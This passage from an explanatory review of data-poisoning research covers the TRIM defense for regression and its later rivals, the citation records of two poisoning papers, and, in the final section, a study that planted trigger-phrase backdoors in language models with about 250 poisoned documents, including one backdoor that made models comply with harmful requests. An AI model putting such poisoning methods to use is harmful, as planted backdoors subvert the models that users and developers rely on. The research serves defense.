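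The bound also applies only to the clean points that TRIM keeps. If the attacker's single poisoned value is 0.27 instead of 1.0, the four points that fit best are 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so TRIM discards the genuine 0.20 and predicts 0.2475. The error on the three remaining clean points is within the bound, but the MSE on all four is 61% higher than the clean model's, above the 33% bound for this α. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the two errors should be close when α is small, which is reasonable for large data sets but isn't part of the proof. The prediction is still only 0.0175 off, so the attack avoids removal but is much weaker.

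### TRIM against older defenses

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with three established methods. Huber regression gives large residuals less weight than squaring would. RANSAC fits models to random subsets and rejects those that leave too many outliers. RONI, originally a defense for spam filters, drops training points that make the model worse when added. The results for ridge regression on house prices, under the OptP attack, were:

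| Defense | MSE relative to the unpoisoned model | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.22 times | – |
| Huber | about 198 times | 7.86 seconds |
| RONI | about 71 times | 15.69 seconds |
| RANSAC | 4.66 times | 0.33 seconds |
| TRIM | within 1% | 0.02 seconds |

In these experiments, Huber and RONI made the models worse on balance. With TRIM, the error on ridge and LASSO stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, except in one case on house prices where it was 6.42% lower, apparently because TRIM removed a few unusual clean points.

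The comparison favored TRIM in two ways. TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points, and OptP chose its points to damage an undefended model, not to get past TRIM. These experiments didn't test an attacker who expects TRIM and would therefore choose different points, though the guarantee covers that case.

### When the defender doesn't know how much poison there is

The most common objection to TRIM is that a real defender won't know the number of poisoned points. Müller and colleagues write that the 2018 evaluation relied on "an oracle" for this number. They poisoned the three data sets from that evaluation at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Guessing too low left poisoned points in the data, guessing too high removed useful clean points, and both raised the error on new data.

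The six-point example shows the first problem. If two points are poisoned and TRIM removes only one, it keeps the four clean values and one poisoned value of 1.0. Its prediction is then 0.384, which is as bad as having no defense against a single poisoned point.

Müller and colleagues' solution, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses at the number of poisoned points and finds where the training error stops dropping sharply. In the example, the lowest possible training error is 0.132 with no points removed, 0.095 with one, 0.0005 with two and 0.0003 with three. The sharp drop ends at two, the true number. On 26 data sets poisoned with Flip, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. In the Warfarin test, it brought the median error back to 8.51, compared with 8.49 on clean data. The method relies on poisoned points having much larger errors than clean ones, so it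 should work less well when they don't.

Wen and colleagues suggest assuming a poisoning rate of 20%, the most that earlier research usually considered. Their defense, Proda, fits a model to each of many small random groups of points, enough that at least one group is almost certainly free of poison. It then refits each model on the points closest to it and keeps the model with the smallest error. In their tests, assuming too much poison did no harm, which seems to contradict Müller and colleagues. This is probably because Wen and colleagues appear to measure the error on the training points that the defense kept. That error falls as a defense discards more points, and on their bike-sharing data it was practically zero. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, so their warning about guessing too high is more convincing.

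Proda also has a better worst-case running time than TRIM but can be much slower in practice. With groups of 50 points and a poisoning rate of 20%, Wen and colleagues calculate that Proda takes 807 seconds and TRIM takes an average of 0.02 seconds.

### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Knowing the right number doesn't help if the poisoned points have small residuals. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built an attack around this weakness. Their attacker maximizes

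a × (the model's error) − (1 − a) × (the risk of detection)

where a is between 0 and 1. The risk is lowest for points about as far from the clean trend as a typical clean point is. Lowering a makes each poisoned point less harmful but harder to spot.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a defense that looks for points with an unusual influence on training, on four real data sets. With *a* at 0.1, most defenses gave worse predictions than no defense at all. In a synthetic example of how this can happen, TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. In another synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up more than about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number. The researchers think that so many poisoned points pull the model close enough to them that the clean points have the larger residuals.

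How serious this is depends on how much data an attacker can control. TRIM still generally did well at low poisoning rates, and 24% is above the 20% limit in the 2018 paper. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that higher rates are realistic when the data come from many identical sensors, because one security flaw could expose them all.

Their alternative, BayesClean, fits a regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects points that fall too far outside the expected range. Poison tends to widen that range, which makes the defense less likely to reject clean points. BayesClean doesn't require the poisoning rate as an input. It did better than most other defenses once the rate passed 20% to 30%, and performed about as well as they did against small, aggressive attacks.

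TRIM can also fail when the attacker targets one group within the data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives an example in which the attacker added 30 poisoned points to a group of only 20 real ones. TRIM misidentified the real points as poisoned and removed them, which made the damage worse. TRIM was not designed for this kind of integrity attack, but a defender may not know which kind to expect.

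### Guarantees for single predictions

Even when TRIM's guarantee holds, it limits only the average error, so an individual patient's predicted dose could still be unsafe. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) provides guarantees for individual predictions, and its method isn't limited to linear models.

In its simplest form, the defender splits the training data into T separate blocks, with T odd, trains one model on each, and uses the median of their predictions. Each poisoned point can corrupt only one model. If m of the models predict a value below some safety limit, the median is certain to stay below it as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

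R = m − (T + 1)/2

points. For example, with 101 models, 90 of them below the limit, R is 90 − 51 = 39. The defender doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate to train the models or calculate R.

Across their regression and classification tests, Hammoudeh and Lowd could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions when the attacker changed 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker changed 4%. Their method trains each model on only a fraction of the data, which can make the model less accurate. Later methods extend guarantees to neural networks, but according to *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), their approximations leave those guarantees incomplete.

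## How often the two papers are cited, and for what

Both papers have far more citations than most computer security research, but the totals vary by database. The best figures for the 2018 paper come from the University of Cagliari, co-author Biggio's institution. In June 2026, its online record for the paper listed 728 citations in Scopus and 561 in Web of Science, two large databases of academic literature.

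The citation count for the 2017 paper is less certain. A site that collects numbers from other databases listed about 1,671 in April 2026.

### Why the counts differ

Scopus and Web of Science mostly count citations from the journals and conferences they select. Their selections differ, which is why Scopus lists 30% more citations of the 2018 paper than Web of Science does. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints, theses and reports it finds on the web, so its counts are usually higher. This matters in machine learning, where many papers first appear as preprints and some never appear anywhere else.

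The 2017 paper seems to have been released only as a preprint. Chen and colleagues posted a single version on 15 December 2017, and its preprint record still lists no journal reference. Databases built around journals and conference proceedings are therefore a poor guide to how often it is cited.

Citation counts also depend on the date. Exaly's *battista biggio publications by year* showed 358 citations for the 2018 paper in May 2024, about half the Scopus figure from two years later. New citations must explain some of that gap, and narrower coverage may explain some too, but the two figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. The same list has two records for Biggio's survey *Wild Patterns*, one as a journal article and another under the short title, with 70 citations of its own.

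Career totals are even less reliable. Rankless' *Xinyun Chen*, a profile of the 2017 paper's first author, shows 7,000 citations but only 622 "indexed" ones, which are citations from papers in the database that other papers have cited in turn. The profile also lists the *Journal of Colloid and Interface Science* as a place Chen has published, which suggests that the database has mixed up two people with the same name. Li's name is an even bigger problem, since dblp numbers its Bo Lis up to 131.

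### How the papers compare with others

MLSEC's *Security Papers from the 2010s* ranks papers by their Google Scholar citations. It covers the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the 2018 paper appeared, but doesn't list that paper among the ten most cited of its year. The tenth had 1,395 citations, so the 2018 paper probably had no more than that in mid-2025.

The 2018 paper may still be cited unusually often for its year. The ranking gives each paper's citations relative to the average for its year, and those percentages imply an average of about 136 for papers from 2018. Scopus counts 728 citations for this paper, more than five times that average. The two figures come from different databases and dates, but Scopus usually finds fewer citations than Google Scholar, so the difference in databases probably makes the ratio too low.

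MLSEC's *Influential Security Papers* ranking covers only papers from selected security conferences, so the 2017 paper can't appear in it. The aggregator's count of 1,671 citations would otherwise place the paper in the top ten from 2017, where the tenth paper had 966. The ranking ended in September 2025 after Google began using CAPTCHAs to block automated access to Google Scholar.

Three other papers on backdoors and three of Li's later papers are useful for comparing citation counts. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* describes another way to plant a backdoor, while *Fine-Pruning* and *Neural Cleanse* propose defenses. Li later co-wrote *TextBugger*, about small changes to text that fool a classifier; the backdoor detector *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*; and the certified defense *RAB*. The figures for the last two come from MLSEC's *Security Papers from the 2020s*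 and date from late 2024. The other figures date from mid-2025.

| Paper | Year | Google Scholar citations | Compared with the average for its year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 2019 | 1,859 | 17 times |
| *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* | 2018 | 1,608 | 12 times |
| *Fine-Pruning* | 2018 | 1,395 | 10 times |
| *TextBugger* | 2019 | 917 | 9 times |
| *Detecting AI Trojans* | 2021 | 355 | 8 times |
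| *RAB* | 2023 | 177 | 14 times |

The last column partly corrects for age. *RAB* has the fewest citations in the table, but less than two years after its 2023 conference publication it had already been cited far more than most papers published alongside it. It may have gained some early citations because a preprint had been available since 2020. The 2018 paper's multiple of about five is lower than any in that column, though a Google Scholar count would probably raise it.

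### What researchers use the papers for

A citation can mean that someone rebuilt an attack and tested it for weeks, or that they needed a source for the statement that such attacks exist. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites four references for a single sentence about backdoors that embed trigger patterns in training data. Each of the four gains one citation, as it would from a paper entirely about it.

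Surveys like this one add many such citations. Zhao and colleagues list twelve earlier surveys of poisoning from 2019 to 2024. Chen, Song and Li co-wrote one of them, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, so three of the five people who wrote the 2017 backdoor paper also helped write a standard overview of the field.

Benchmarks use the 2017 paper more heavily. BackdoorBench tests every defense against a set of attacks that includes the paper's blended trigger, which remains hard to remove. Researchers who test a new defense on the benchmark run a version of the 2017 attack even if they cite only BackdoorBench, so a citation count can understate a paper's use as well as overstate it.

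The 2018 paper has a similar role in research on regression. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger tested its statistical attack and built their own defense on top of TRIM. Wen and colleagues used both the paper's attack and its defense for comparison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues were still testing new attacks against TRIM in 2026. All three groups found weaknesses by running the method, so these citations are better evidence of influence than a mention in a list.

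SecML's *Class 11*, from a 2018 graduate seminar, already summarizes the 2018 paper alongside research on clean-label poisoning. The 2017 paper shares credit for backdoor attacks with BadNets, which Severi and Oprea (2021) teach in *Lecture9 Notes* as the paper that introduced them. Oprea knew Li's research, having worked with Li on the 2018 paper, and BadNets did appear before Li's backdoor paper.

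Oprea, a co-author of the 2018 paper, has since helped to shape how a US government agency describes poisoning in its guidance. Northeastern University lists her as a co-author of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defenses from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She also wrote *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning* with two NIST researchers, Anoop Singhal and Apostol Vassilev. This work is stronger evidence of her influence than of the 2018 paper's.

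### A small number of samples in language models

The 2017 paper's most striking result was that 57 poisoned photos among 600,000 could be enough to plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues used only one collection of photos, so they couldn't tell whether an attacker would need more poisoned photos for a larger training set. If the necessary share stayed the same, an attacker would need ten times as many for a training set ten times as large.

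Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch, ranging from one with 600 million parameters trained on about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 260 billion. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

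About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens, about one-sixtieth of the share that the 57 photos made up.

One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase. Adding clean documents makes the poison a smaller share of the training data, but it gives the model almost no examples of the phrase followed by normal text, so it does little to weaken the association. In the face recognition attack, by contrast, the poisoned photos compete with the target's real ones.

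The similarity between the two results doesn't show that one led to the other. The later experiments tested a fairly harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, with a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.
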